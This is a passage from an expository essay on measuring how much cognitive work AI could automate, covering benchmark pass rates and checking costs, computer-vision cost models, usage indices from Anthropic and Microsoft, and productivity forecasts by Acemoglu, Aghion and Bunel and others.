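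AI with a high pass rate can also save very little time if checking its work takes nearly as long as doing the task. An accountant might need an hour to reconcile a ledger and 45 minutes to check a reconciliation, because checking involves tracing every figure to its source. If AI passes 90% of the time and takes no time to run, the accountant's expected time is 45 + 0.1 × 60, or 51 minutes, a saving of 15%. A designer might need an hour to draw an icon but only three minutes to judge one. If AI passes only 40% of the time, the designer's expected time is 3 + 0.6 × 60, or 39 minutes, a saving of 35%.

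The accountant's saving disappears if some errors get past the check. If one reconciliation in 50 contains a mistake that later takes ten hours to fix, that adds an average of 12 minutes to each reconciliation, and the accountant would have been better off without the AI. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. Experts who looked again at the tasks GPT-5 had lost rated about 3% of its failures as catastrophic, such as insulting a customer or giving a wrong diagnosis. That is at most about 2% of everything it produced, which may be tolerable for marketing copy but not for prescriptions.

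In other ways the model understates AI's value. It counts failed output as worthless, although graders most often rated GPT-5's failures as usable but not as good as the professional's work. It also leaves out the time somebody would have spent reviewing the professional's work. But repairing a failed draft is not always quicker than starting again. In Epoch AI's February test, the researcher Anson Ho gave Claude about forty comments on a draft article over two rounds, and still decided it would be easier to rewrite the piece from scratch.

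A professional could also run the AI again after a failure. If every new attempt had the same 39% chance of success, a professional who kept trying until one passed would need 291 minutes on average, a saving of 28%. This assumes that failures are random. If a model fails because it cannot do that sort of task at all, further attempts only add reviewing time.

Whether AI fails through bad luck or inability greatly affects the share of work it could automate. If AI passes half of all tasks but its failures are unpredictable, someone has to review everything, and the saving on GDPval's figures is 22%. If people know in advance which half it can do, they can give it only those tasks, and the saving rises to 36%, or almost 50% if they trust it enough to stop reviewing. A 50% pass rate could mean that AI reliably does half of the kinds of work in the sample, or that it does every kind half of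 the time and can't do any of them unsupervised. Estimating Davidson's share requires knowing which kinds of work AI does reliably, and a single average doesn't show that.

The cost of running the AI can also matter. GPT-5 cost less than a dollar per task on GDPval, but on the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project, three quarters of the median cost of having a freelancer do the work.

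### Work that is hard to put in a test

A sample can only include jobs that researchers can copy, give to an AI and grade, which rules out much of what professionals do.

The jobs in these tests have unusually clear instructions. GDPval's requests went through an average of five human reviews, and they specify what to produce and often where to find the data. Patwardhan and colleagues also tested versions 42% as long that left out such help. GPT-5 did worse on these, mainly because it struggled to work out the context. An organisation could fix part of this within a year by writing better instructions and giving AI access to its files. But deciding what needs doing is often the most valuable part of a professional's job, and a person has to do that part to write complete instructions.

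Long projects are also scarce in both tests. The typical job takes a professional a day or two at most, whereas a product launch or a court case can take months and change direction several times. The best evidence on open-ended work comes from AI research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* describes a test in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power to work on the central question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's original authors graded the results. The agents completed all the engineering without help but made little progress on the question. The test covered only two papers, so this result is suggestive at best, though it matches the pattern in Epoch's results.

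Both tests leave out almost all work with other people. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that require dealing with the client, such as tutoring, or working in a team, such as project management. GDPval excludes communication between people, along with tasks that require confidential personal data, specialised company software or a lot of unwritten knowledge. A full score on either test would not show whether AI could chair a difficult meeting or notice that two departments are working from different figures.

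Evaluators in a test bear no responsibility for the result, whereas an architect who signs a faulty floor plan may have to pay for the building. The Remote Labor Index's evaluators spent an average of 11 minutes on each product and had a finished professional version to compare it with. A real client has no such version, and one with a lot to lose would check for longer, which would reduce the saving from using AI even if the pass rate stayed the same.

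Finally, the tests leave out thinking that depends on being physically present. When a nurse notices that a patient looks worse than yesterday, no file contains what the nurse saw, so researchers can't give the task to a model and grade the result. Pass rates from GDPval and the Remote Labor Index therefore don't cover this part of the wage bill.

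## Which tasks are worth handing to AI, and which are being handed over

Even after AI passes a test, an employer still has to work out whether using it would save money, as Davidson's definition requires. That depends on both how good the AI is and how much paid work a single system can replace.

### What a custom-built system had to replace

An influential early estimate covers work that people do by looking, such as inspecting products for defects, which tests on digital files mostly leave out. Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond AI Exposure*, identified 414 visual tasks in US businesses outside farming. For each one, they asked whether a firm would save money by replacing the people who do it with computer vision, which is AI that interprets images. They compared two costs over five years:

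*cost of the system = building it + training data + computing power + maintenance and retraining*

*cost of the labour = pay and benefits per worker × share of the job the task takes up × number of workers in the firm who do it*

The researchers surveyed people familiar with each task about how accurate a system would have to be to do it. They then estimated the cost of a system that accurate, so that the worker and the system would be worth about the same to the firm and differ only in cost.

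Svanberg and colleagues give the example of a small bakery with five bakers, who each earn $48,000 a year. Checking ingredients makes up about 6% of their duties, so it costs the firm about $14,000 a year. From a single earlier project, they estimate that the engineering for one system would cost $1,765,000 up front and $242,840 a year for maintenance. Over five years, with later costs discounted at 5% a year, the total is about $2.9 million, excluding data and computing. At these prices, a firm would need about 150 bakers for the system to pay for itself.

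Visual tasks made up 1.6% of all pay in these businesses. Firms would save money by automating 23% of that, or about 0.4% of all pay. Changing the assumptions shows what held the figure down:

| Assumption | Share of pay for visual tasks worth automating |
|---|---|
| Base case | 23% |
| The system is worth twice as much to the firm as the worker | 30% |
| The most favourable change to any single cost | 33% |
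| Data and computing are free, and a small team does the engineering | 49% |
| One system does each task for the whole US economy | 88% |

Sharing a system among firms raises the figure more than cutting its cost for a single firm. Svanberg and colleagues doubted that sharing would happen quickly. Sellers would have to win over many firms, some of which would refuse to share their data. A system trained to find broken bones in X-rays might also be useless for ultrasound scans.

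The 23% estimate is now dated, because it uses 2022 wages and 2023 computing prices and assumes that each firm pays to adapt a vision system to each task. Many firms now start with a general model that already performs some tasks well enough, and the model's developer has spread the cost of building it over all its customers. The 88% case is closer to how companies sell AI today, although it leaves out the cost of fitting the AI into each firm's work. The projections also depend heavily on how fast system costs fall. If costs halved every year, half of the visual work would be cost-effective to automate by 2026, but if they fell by only 10% a year, the share would still be less than half in 2042.

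### Why the last points of accuracy cost most

The 2024 study treated automation as all or nothing. A follow-up, *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), allowed each firm to choose how accurate a system to buy and to keep people for whatever the system can't do.

Accuracy gets more expensive as it rises because each extra training example improves an AI system less than the one before. In the cost formula that Svanberg and colleagues used, halving a system's error rate takes about 320 times as much training data. Going from 90% to 95% accuracy would therefore cost far more than reaching 90%. The exact cost of exceeding 95%, which about 40% of the visual tasks required, is uncertain because the formula's underlying data stopped there.

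A firm does best to stop improving a system when the next improvement would cost more than the labour it would save. In an example with invented figures, a factory pays people $100,000 a year to inspect parts and can choose between three systems.

| System | Cost a year | Inspection work replaced | Saving for one factory | Saving per factory if ten share the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $20,000 | 60% | $40,000 | $58,000 |
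| Good | $45,000 | 80% | $35,000 | $75,500 |
| Near-perfect | $150,000 | 100% | −$50,000 | $85,000 |

A single factory should buy the basic system and keep its inspectors for the remaining 40% of the work, but ten factories that share the cost should buy the near-perfect system, because each pays only $15,000.

Li and colleagues ran this kind of comparison for 420 visual tasks. They estimated how much labour a given level of accuracy saves by using entropy, a measure of how much uncertainty a decision has to resolve. Sorting parts into sixteen bins involves more uncertainty than sorting them into two, and usually takes longer. If AI's suggestion removes most of the uncertainty, a person needs less time to finish.

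Li and colleagues found that firms acting alone could profitably automate about 11% of the pay for visual tasks, mostly through partial automation. They built a new cost model and separated the visual part of each task from the rest, which probably left less labour for a system to replace, so the drop from 23% doesn't mean that AI became worse or more expensive. The share rises sharply when one system serves the whole economy, and firms that adopt a system typically automate the large majority of the task.

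Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation will often be the cheapest arrangement even in the long run, and they expect this to hold for language models too. But their own result on cost sharing weakens the case, because a developer with millions of customers can afford accuracy that no single firm would pay for. The cost of the last few points of accuracy may therefore not limit general-purpose models for long. Checking costs are harder to share because each firm has to check its own work.

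Partial automation still counts towards Davidson's share because he divides tasks finely. If AI profitably does 60% of the inspection work, that 60% can count as a smaller task that AI has automated.

### Matching conversations to tasks

Cost models predict which tasks firms should hand to AI. AI companies also have records of how people use their products, and several have matched these records to O\*NET's list of tasks.

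The longest-running series is the Anthropic Economic Index, which began in February 2025 and uses Claude to read the transcripts. For the report *Economic primitives*, Anthropic (2026) had Claude answer set questions about anonymised transcripts from November 2025, including how difficult each task was, whether it was for work, and whether Claude succeeded. The transcripts came from the Claude.ai chat service and from the API, which firms use to connect Claude to their own software.

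*Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) is a Microsoft study of 200,000 US conversations with Bing Copilot, a free chatbot, from January to September 2024. Half the conversations are a random sample, and the other half come from those that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. The study uses 332 general work activities from O\*NET instead of its job-specific tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4o summarised each conversation, and a separate OpenAI model, which turns text into numbers so that meanings can be compared, ranked the activities by similarity to the summary. GPT-4o then judged whether each activity matched.

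Tomlinson and colleagues ran these steps separately for what the user wanted to achieve and what Copilot did. If a user asks how to unblock a drain, their goal is a plumbing repair, but Copilot only explains. In 40% of conversations, the two sets of activities did not overlap at all. The distinction is useful for estimating automation because the drain conversation is evidence that AI can help with plumbing, but not that it could replace any of a plumber's work.

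Tomlinson and colleagues then gave each occupation a score:

*score = sum over its activities of (weight of the activity × share of conversations in which Copilot completed the task × share in which it could handle at least a moderate part of the activity)*

An activity enters the sum only if it makes up at least 0.05% of all Copilot activity. If a qualifying activity has 40% of an occupation's weight, Copilot completes the task 80% of the time, and it handles at least a moderate part of the work in half of the conversations, the activity adds 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.16. The scores depend heavily on the threshold, so they are better for comparing occupations than for estimating a total. The matching is also imprecise. On a scale where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.40 between GPT-4o's labels and a person's, and 0.51 between two people's.

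Google's *AI & Economy ATLAS* is a similar study of conversations with its Gemini model. According to Tomlinson and colleagues, both Google and Anthropic match conversations, or clusters of them, to tasks in particular occupations. This can hide how widely a skill applies. People in hundreds of occupations write letters, but a conversation about a letter may count towards only one of them. Microsoft's method counts it towards every occupation that involves the activity, which risks including jobs whose letters are quite different.

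### What the records show

People use AI mostly for work with information. In the Copilot study, the most common goals were learning, communicating, explaining and writing, and computer and mathematical jobs, sales, and administrative support scored highest. Use became more varied over the nine months, as the number of kinds of user goal that made up three quarters of activity rose from 20 to 28.

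Claude's users lean more towards programming, which made up 36% of use in Anthropic's September 2025 report. Anthropic reported that the November 2025 transcripts covered more than 3,000 different tasks, but the ten most common accounted for 24% of conversations. By February 2026 the top ten's share had fallen to 19%, according to a later report reposted on xskill, partly because programmers were moving from the chat service to automated workflows on the API.

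Anthropic also separates automation, in which the user hands Claude a task, from augmentation, in which the two work on it together. Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) describes people using AI more as a collaborator in the first report. The share of conversations in which users delegated the whole task then rose from 27% to 39%, and automation overtook augmentation in the September 2025 report. Anthropic's possible explanations, according to eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study*, are that Claude had become better at getting things right the first time and that users had come to trust it more. But in the November 2025 data, augmentation was again just over half of chat use, so the chat records don't show a steady move towards automation.

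In its September 2025 report, Anthropic classed 77% of business use through the API as automation, compared with about 50% of use on Claude.ai. The API figure is stronger evidence that work is being handed to AI, since a firm that has connected Claude to its software has usually decided to use it repeatedly. But it doesn't show whether a person used to do the work, or whether someone checks the result.

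### Why "a quarter of their tasks" is less than it sounds

The Decoder reports that the share of occupations using AI for at least a quarter of their tasks, as measured by the index, rose from 36% in February 2025 to about 49% by February 2026.

A task can count as covered once it appears in enough of the sampled conversations, even if most people in the occupation still do it without AI. Suppose an occupation has three tasks that take equal time, and people use Claude for one of them often enough for it to count. A third of the tasks are then covered. If a tenth of the workers use AI for that task and it halves their time, AI does 1/3 × 1/10 × 1/2 of the occupation's work, which is less than 2%. The adoption share in this report is much closer to that figure than to one third.

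PPC Land reports that personal use rose from 35% to 42% of Claude.ai conversations between the November and February samples, while Anthropic was running a Super Bowl advertising campaign. A growing number of simple questions about sport and the weather also lowered the average US wage for occupations that match Claude's tasks, from $49.30 an hour in January 2025 to $47.90 in February 2026. That is still well above the US average of $37.30.

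Transcripts also don't show what happened to the output. If a lawyer has Claude draft a contract clause and then deletes it, the transcript looks the same as if she had sent it to the client. Anthropic has begun to address this by surveying users. Enterprise DNA (2026), a training company, reports that about half of the roughly 9,700 people in the June 2026 survey thought AI could already handle 50% or more of their work tasks. These are AI users' opinions about what it could do, so they are closer to an exposure rating than to a record of adoption.

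Claude's data also leave out work done with other AI products, such as reports drafted with ChatGPT. Claude's coverage could therefore understate total AI use, even though it exaggerates how much of each task AI does. The gap is probably largest where specialised products dominate. This may be why court reporters scored so low after Mouchel and colleagues adjusted their ratings towards Claude's use, since people who want AI to transcribe speech use a program made for that.

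### The 26% inside Anthropic

In September 2026, many news outlets reported that Claude "leads" 26% of work. The figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* and covers only Anthropic's own AI research and development.

Anthropic rated this work on a scale from Epoch AI that runs from level 0 (no AI involvement) to level 5 (no human involvement). At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI does most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that 26% of the work was at level 4 in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at level 3 or above in August, and none had reached level 5.

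Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the figures are based on Anthropic's internal records, such as Slack messages. Anthropic's own models do the assessment, and the company describes the index as an early-stage tool. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's Index Does Not Test Whether AI Will Beat Researchers* (2026) points out that the index records how people and AI divide the work, not how good the AI is at research. A manager could hand over more tasks simply because supervising AI had become more convenient.

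Anthropic's staff have early access to the models, know how to use them and do most of their work on computers, so they face few of the usual obstacles to using AI. The 26% is therefore a poor guide to the wider economy, but the rise from under 1% in six months suggests that use can grow very quickly when those obstacles are small.

### Why people use AI for less than it could do

Even in computer and mathematical jobs, where AI performs comparatively well, Claude's actual use covers only 33% of tasks, while AI could in theory do 94%. Anthropic calls the 33% figure observed exposure.

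Overgenerous ratings probably explain a gap like this in some occupations. Wan and colleagues found much smaller time savings when they had a language model go through tasks step by step. For software, however, the evidence mostly suggests that the ratings were not too generous. Tomlinson and colleagues' Copilot scores correlated at 0.73 with the 2023 ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, and where the two differed, the ratings seemed to have underestimated AI's relevance to software developers and proofreaders. Anthropic's figure of more than 90% at level 3 or above also suggests that AI can take part in nearly all of this work when an organisation is set up for it.

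Slow adoption is a better explanation for software. Only 40% of US employees said they used AI at work in 2025, according to Anthropic, though that was double the share in 2023. Coding agents have since become more common on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The share of projects there that show activity by agents has more than doubled since late 2025, according to Anthropic's study of about 400,000 sessions with its own agent, Claude Code. But Claude Code still accounted for only 4.5% of public code changes on GitHub, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Many programmers use other agents or keep their code private, so the total share for all agents is certainly higher, but much of the world's programming has yet to change as Anthropic's has.

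Countries differ in the same way. Anthropic found that countries with 1% higher GDP per person use Claude 0.7% more, relative to their working-age population. Richer countries have better internet connections and more office work, so this partly reflects how much work there is for AI to do. Within firms, AI often lacks the information it needs. It can't do complex legal or medical work without the relevant files, and Dataconomy, summarising the September 2025 report, names the effort of organising a firm's data as a major obstacle to advanced use. Davidson's definition gives an organisation a year to finish this kind of work, so AI may still be able to "readily automate" a task even if disorganised files currently prevent the firm from using it.

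The price of AI explains less about most chat use, since an office worker can try a chatbot for free. Price matters more for agents that run for hours, though it is falling. For a small firm, the time it takes to set up the AI is often a bigger obstacle than the price. A bakery that couldn't justify a custom vision system can now photograph its flour and ask a general model about it. But someone still has to take the photograph, read the answer and decide whether to trust it, so even free AI saves no time if a baker can judge the flour at a glance.

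Whether people can trust the answer may matter most outside programming. Anthropic reports that Claude, by its own assessment, succeeded at 66% of tasks that require a college degree and 70% of those that need less than a high school education. People mostly bring Claude the tasks they expect it to manage, so its success rate on the tasks they keep for themselves could be much lower, and the small gap may not mean that hard tasks are nearly as safe to delegate as easy ones. Even at these success rates, failures were common enough that Anthropic substantially cut its forecast of AI's effect on US productivity once it took them into account, according to The Decoder.

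Unreliable output also limits organisations that have already adopted AI, because people have to check what it produces. The Next Web reports that as Claude wrote more of Anthropic's code, Anthropic found that its human reviewers could no longer keep up, and reviewing replaced writing as the step that limited how fast the company could work.

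## Putting a price on a share: wages and cost savings

The dollar value of a share of cognitive work depends on whether one counts what people earn for doing it or what the economy gains when AI does it instead. The wage figure is easier to estimate and usually much larger.

### What people earn for the work

In his report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson puts world GDP at about $100 trillion a year, with about half going to workers. Automating 20% of the work is then worth 20% of $50 trillion, or $10 trillion a year, and automating 1% is worth about $0.5 trillion. These figures are a bit high because they include pay for physical labour, but Davidson expects AI to produce more than the people it replaces, which would make them too low.

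Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, prices only remote work. He starts from Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman's (2020) finding that jobs people can do from home account for 46% of US wages. Workers receive about 60% of US GDP, so these jobs pay about $7.4 trillion a year. The US produces about a quarter of the world's output, so multiplying by four gives roughly $30 trillion worldwide. Remote jobs make up a smaller share of total pay in most other countries, so Erdil makes a rough judgement and lowers the figure by a third, to about $20 trillion.

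World GDP has grown to roughly $120 trillion since Davidson's estimate, which raises each of his figures by a fifth.

| Share automated | All work, with GDP at $100 trillion | All work, with GDP at $120 trillion | Remote work only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.5 trillion | $0.6 trillion | $0.2 trillion |
| 5% | $2.5 trillion | $3 trillion | $1 trillion |
| 20% | $10 trillion | $12 trillion | $4 trillion |
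| 50% | $25 trillion | $30 trillion | $10 trillion |
| 100% | $50 trillion | $60 trillion | $20 trillion |

Total pay for cognitive work, as Davidson defines it, should fall between total pay for remote work and total pay for all work, because it covers the thinking people do in on-site jobs, which Erdil leaves out, but not their physical labour. On the older GDP figure, 20% of cognitive work is therefore worth between $4 trillion and $10 trillion a year in wages.

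### Why replaced wages are not extra output

Davidson describes his 20% milestone as AI that could readily add about $10 trillion a year to world GDP. As on the island, output would rise by the full amount only if the AI cost almost nothing and everyone it displaced found equally valuable work.

Suppose instead that running, maintaining and checking the AI costs $6 trillion a year, which leaves a gain of at most $4 trillion. If 40% of the displaced workers' labour goes unused, the world loses $4 trillion and is no better off. Firms would still automate, because each saves money whether or not its former employees find other jobs.

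Wages also become a poor guide to value once a task is cheap. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* gives the example of multiplying two four-digit numbers, which takes a person about a minute. A smartphone can do about 500 billion such calculations in the same time. Priced at a human wage of $20 an hour, one phone's work over a year would be worth more than 700 times world GDP. That figure is meaningless because nobody would have paid people to do that much arithmetic. Replaced wages can only be used to value the amount of work people did before the task was automated.

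### From cost savings to productivity

A better estimate of the gain in output starts from the costs AI saves. Economists often use Hulten's theorem for this. Suppose a country spends 2% of its GDP on bookkeeping, and new software makes bookkeeping 10% cheaper. The saving is 0.2% of GDP. If markets work well, the freed workers and equipment can produce about as much elsewhere as they cost in bookkeeping, so the country can produce about 0.2% more with the same resources. In general, the gain in TFP is roughly the activity's share of GDP multiplied by the fraction by which its cost falls.

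Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applies this to AI by adding up the savings on every task it affects. The calculation comes down to four numbers:

*TFP gain = E × P × C × L*

- E is the exposed share, measured here as a share of GDP.
- P is the share of those tasks that firms can profitably automate within the period.
- C is the average saving in labour costs on the tasks they do automate.
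- L is the labour share, or how much of the cost of those tasks is pay. It enters because the savings apply to labour, while the firm still needs its buildings and other equipment.

Acemoglu took his exposed share from the 2023 ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, and his profitable share, 23%, from the study of computer vision by Svanberg and colleagues. His figure for cost savings comes from experiments that compared people working with and without AI. For every $100 of US GDP, exposed tasks account for $20. Firms can profitably automate 23% of that, or $4.60. Pay makes up 53.5% of the $4.60, or $2.46, and AI saves 27% of the pay, or 66 cents. TFP therefore rises by 0.66% over ten years:

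*0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066*

The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel (2024) used the same formula with higher inputs, which the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets beside Acemoglu's. In their case, exposed tasks account for $60 of every $100 and firms automate half of them, or $30. Pay makes up 57% of the $30, or $17.10, and AI saves 40% of the pay, or $6.84:

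*0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 0.068*

In a $30 trillion economy, about the size of the US, Acemoglu's result means about $0.2 trillion of extra output a year by the end of the decade, and Aghion and Bunel's means about $2 trillion. Neither figure includes output from extra capital that firms invest in because of AI. This is probably why Acemoglu forecasts a larger rise in GDP, about 1.5% over ten years, than in TFP.

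The formula also gives a lower value for Davidson's milestone than replaced wages do. If AI automates 20% of the world's work and half of GDP goes to workers, the replaced wages total $10 trillion a year, while the gain is $2.7 trillion with Acemoglu's cost saving and $4 trillion with Aghion and Bunel's.

### Where the tenfold gap comes from

Because the formula multiplies its inputs, modest disagreements about each one can produce a large disagreement about the result. The fifth column below shows how Acemoglu's 0.66% changes when each input alone is replaced with Aghion and Bunel's value. The last column divides the whole gap among the four inputs, using logarithms so that their contributions add up to 100%.

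| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | Acemoglu's result with this input changed | Part of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed share | 20% | 60% | 3.0 | 1.99% | 47% |
| Profitable share | 23% | 50% | 2.2 | 1.44% | 33% |
| Cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 | 0.98% | 17% |
| Labour share | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 | 0.71% | 3% |

About 80% of the gap between the two forecasts comes from the first two inputs. Multiplied together, they give the share of the economy's tasks that firms would automate within ten years, which is 4.6% for Acemoglu and 30% for Aghion and Bunel. The forecasts differ much less on how much money AI saves on each task.

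Ratings and tests suggest that Acemoglu's inputs are now too low. When Mouchel and colleagues had newer models rate every task in 2026, average exposure ranged from 31% to 47% depending on the instructions, which falls between the two forecasts. The comparison is rough because those averages count tasks instead of weighting them by value. The 23% is harder to defend, because it describes custom vision systems for single firms, while most of the tasks Acemoglu has in mind involve text and data. Using the same study's figure for one system serving the whole economy, 88%, would raise his result to 2.5% if nothing else changed.

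The cost savings look more realistic. For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues modeled a professional who reviews the AI's work and redoes it if it fails. In that model, the AI's work has to pass about 55% of the time to save 27% of the professional's time, and about 68% of the time to save 40%. The best AI models matched professionals on those tasks by early 2026, so a time saving of about a quarter is a reasonable guess for clearly specified office work. The saving could be much smaller if the instructions are vague or checking takes longer.

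### Acemoglu's case for small numbers

Acemoglu expects little from AI mainly because he thinks most valuable work is hard for it to learn. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) describes how he divides tasks into easy and hard ones. An easy task, such as transcribing audio or working out a tax return, has an objective measure of success and a simple link between action and result. In a hard task, such as diagnosing a cough or hiring someone, the right choice depends heavily on context, and it may never become clear whether the choice was right. AI therefore has no reliable results to learn from in hard tasks and can only copy what people do.

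In an interview reported in Business Today's *Don't be taken by the hype* (2025), he said a system trained this way is "not gonna get much better than the human decision makers". He thought the technology suited predictable work that needs limited judgement, such as basic accounting or routine software engineering, but could not do the work of a chief executive, a professor or a construction worker.

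The experiments that measured AI's savings mostly involved easy tasks, so Daron Acemoglu expects smaller savings on hard ones. His 2024 working paper put the ten-year gain in total factor productivity at 0.71% before adjusting for this and below 0.55% after, according to Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). Many critics still quote the unadjusted figure.

The argument about hard tasks gives less reason to expect a limit on automation than a limit on quality. AI that only copies competent professionals could still replace them if it did the work for less money, and Davidson's definition requires nothing more. Unreliability would prevent this, because a person who can't easily tell a good diagnosis from a bad one also can't cheaply check the AI's.

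Acemoglu's other reason is that new technology spreads slowly. He returned to this in "Will AI replace workers? Not if we build it right", an essay in *People & Technology* (2026), the first issue of Microsoft AI's magazine The Humanist Review. According to Inc. Russia's summary, he estimates that by the end of the 2020s AI will be able to automate simple office and cognitive tasks that make up about 20% of the work in the US economy. Judging by how electricity and computers spread, he expects organisations to automate only a quarter of that within ten years, or about 5% of all work. Business Today's *AI won't take your job anytime soon* quotes him calling the figure "no more than a guesstimate".

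The 5% is a share of tasks, although headlines often report it as a share of jobs. Acemoglu said in the 2025 interview that he did not expect any current occupation to disappear within five or ten years.

The essay's arithmetic is almost the same as the paper's, but the second input means something different. The paper's 23% is the share of exposed tasks that firms could *profitably* automate, while the essay's quarter is the share they will *actually* have automated. A firm may take fifteen years to automate something that would have paid for itself in the first year, so adoption could be slow even if AI could readily automate a large share of work. If the 5% is an adoption forecast, it gives little evidence about when AI will reach Davidson's 20%. On Acemoglu's own numbers, AI could automate work worth 20% of the total by about 2030, although he doesn't require all of it to be profitable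 to automate.

Inc. Russia reports two of his examples. The first central power stations opened in New York and London in the early 1880s, but only half of factories and homes used electricity in the 1920s. By that standard, a quarter in ten years is already fast. But factories had to install wiring and rearrange their machines before electricity was much use, whereas most offices already have the computers and internet connections that AI needs. Anthropic's staff handed work to Claude quickly in 2026, which also suggests that electricity is a poor guide to firms that work mainly on computers.

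The second example, about reliability, is Acemoglu's own use of Dragon, a program he has dictated to since 1997 because of trouble with his hands. A recent version was advertised as 99% accurate, but he still has to reread every email because the remaining 1% can change the meaning of a sentence. If each word has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, a 200-word email contains two mistakes on average, and only about 13% of such emails have none. High accuracy per word can therefore still leave the user with nearly all the checking.

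He concedes in the essay that models have improved faster than he and other experts expected, but he thinks his forecast is holding up because few applications are easy to adopt and change how firms produce. He points out that most firms using AI see no real gains and that AI is not yet visible in productivity statistics. This is weak evidence for his forecast over the others, because the gain he predicts, 0.07 percentage points a year, would be invisible in national statistics, and even Aghion and Bunel's 0.68 points a year would be hard to tell from ordinary fluctuations for the first few years.

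Acemoglu may also have changed his view of the effect on jobs. Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, reports that he now thinks AI will probably displace 10% of jobs within a decade. This doesn't strictly contradict the 5%, because displaced jobs are not the same as automated tasks. But if firms automated 10% of all tasks instead of 4.6%, his formula would give a TFP gain of 1.4%.

### What his critics reply

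The economist Anton Korinek sees task difficulty as a continuum, not a sharp line between easy and hard, according to AI Frontiers. Checking a medical diagnosis is harder than checking a transcript, which is harder than checking a sum, and AI moves up this scale as developers train larger models on more data. On this view, the exposed share grows every year, and a forecast that fixes it at 20% for a decade will be too low even if 20% was right at the start.

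Recent test results favour Korinek on this point. On the Remote Labor Index, whose projects mostly have no single right answer, the best pass rate rose about sixfold in less than a year. But those projects have a written brief and a finished product that a judge can inspect, so the results don't show whether AI can learn work where it takes years to find out if a decision was good.

Other critics accept the method but expect faster adoption. Marginal Revolution calls a gain of 0.71 percentage points *a year* plausible, which is ten times Acemoglu's rate and close to Aghion and Bunel's. Goldman Sachs projects 1.5 points a year, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development barely 0.5. AI Frontiers attributes the gap between these last two forecasts to disagreement over whether regulation, liability and licensing will hold firms back, or whether investors will pay to overcome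 these obstacles once AI is profitable. Unlike electricity, AI might also speed up its own adoption by doing some of the compliance work.

*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a reply to the 2024 working paper, goes through the four ways Acemoglu says AI could raise productivity. The formula covers two of them, automating tasks that people do now and making workers better at the tasks they keep. It leaves out improving tasks that machines already do and creating new tasks. Acemoglu expects little from these two within ten years. His estimate depends heavily on that assumption, because much of the value of earlier technologies came from things nobody did before.

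### Where the formula breaks down

Hulten's theorem is exact only for very small changes. It weights each task by its current share of GDP, and those shares change when AI makes some tasks nearly free.

In a simplified economy, 100 equally paid workers do 100 different tasks, output needs all the tasks in fixed proportions, and there are no other costs. If free AI takes over one task, the 100 workers can share the remaining 99, so output rises by a factor of 100/99. This gain of 1.01% is almost exactly the 1% that the formula gives.

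| Tasks that free AI takes over | Gain according to the formula | Actual gain in this economy |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 1.01% |
| 5% | 5% | 5.3% |
| 20% | 20% | 25% |
| 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 90% | 90% | 900% |

The formula is accurate enough at 5%, but at 90% it misses nine tenths of the gain. The example assumes that every displaced worker can learn any of the remaining tasks and that AI can expand its own output without limit. If workers can't switch, or if factories and energy are scarce, the gain could be far below the last column, and possibly below the formula's figure too. So the formula is adequate for Acemoglu's 4.6%, less so for Aghion and Bunel's 30%, and no use for full automation. The wage method has the same limitation, because its $50 trillion for all work measures what people earn today and is almost no guide to how much the world would produce without needing their labour.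 Even so, multiplying the inputs in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) gives figures close to its published results in all three of its scenarios.

The formula also leaves out the value of new products, because it measures only how much cheaper the things people already buy could become. Many tenants can't afford a $300 legal consultation, so they go without, and the work they would have bought adds nothing to GDP or wages. If AI could give the same advice for $1, those tenants would gain a great deal even though no lawyer lost any work. Similarly, most of the value of phones comes from uses such as maps and video calls, which nobody previously paid clerks to provide.

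The formula also assumes a one-time gain, so once firms have automated the profitable tasks, productivity is permanently higher but grows no faster than before. If AI speeds up research, however, productivity could grow faster for as long as the research continues. Suppose new ideas raise productivity by 1% a year, and AI increases that to 1.5%. After ten years output would be about 5% higher than without AI, which is more than seven times the total gain Acemoglu forecasts, and the gap would continue to widen. AI Frontiers describes a more extreme possibility in which AI systems do the research themselves, so that the number of researchers depends on computing power instead of population. If the number of researchers grew fast enough to outpace the rising difficulty of finding new ideas, economic growth would itself accelerate. Research is a small part of the wage bill, so both the wage method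 and the cost-saving formula would assign a low value to automating it.

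## How bottlenecks change the value of each further share

The cost-saving formula gives the same value to the first percentage point of automated work and the ninetieth, but most work is useful only in combination with other work. If AI drafts a building's plans in a minute, the building still goes up no faster than the bricklayers can lay bricks. Bricklaying is a bottleneck task, which AI cannot yet do and which limits how much output rises when the other tasks become cheap.

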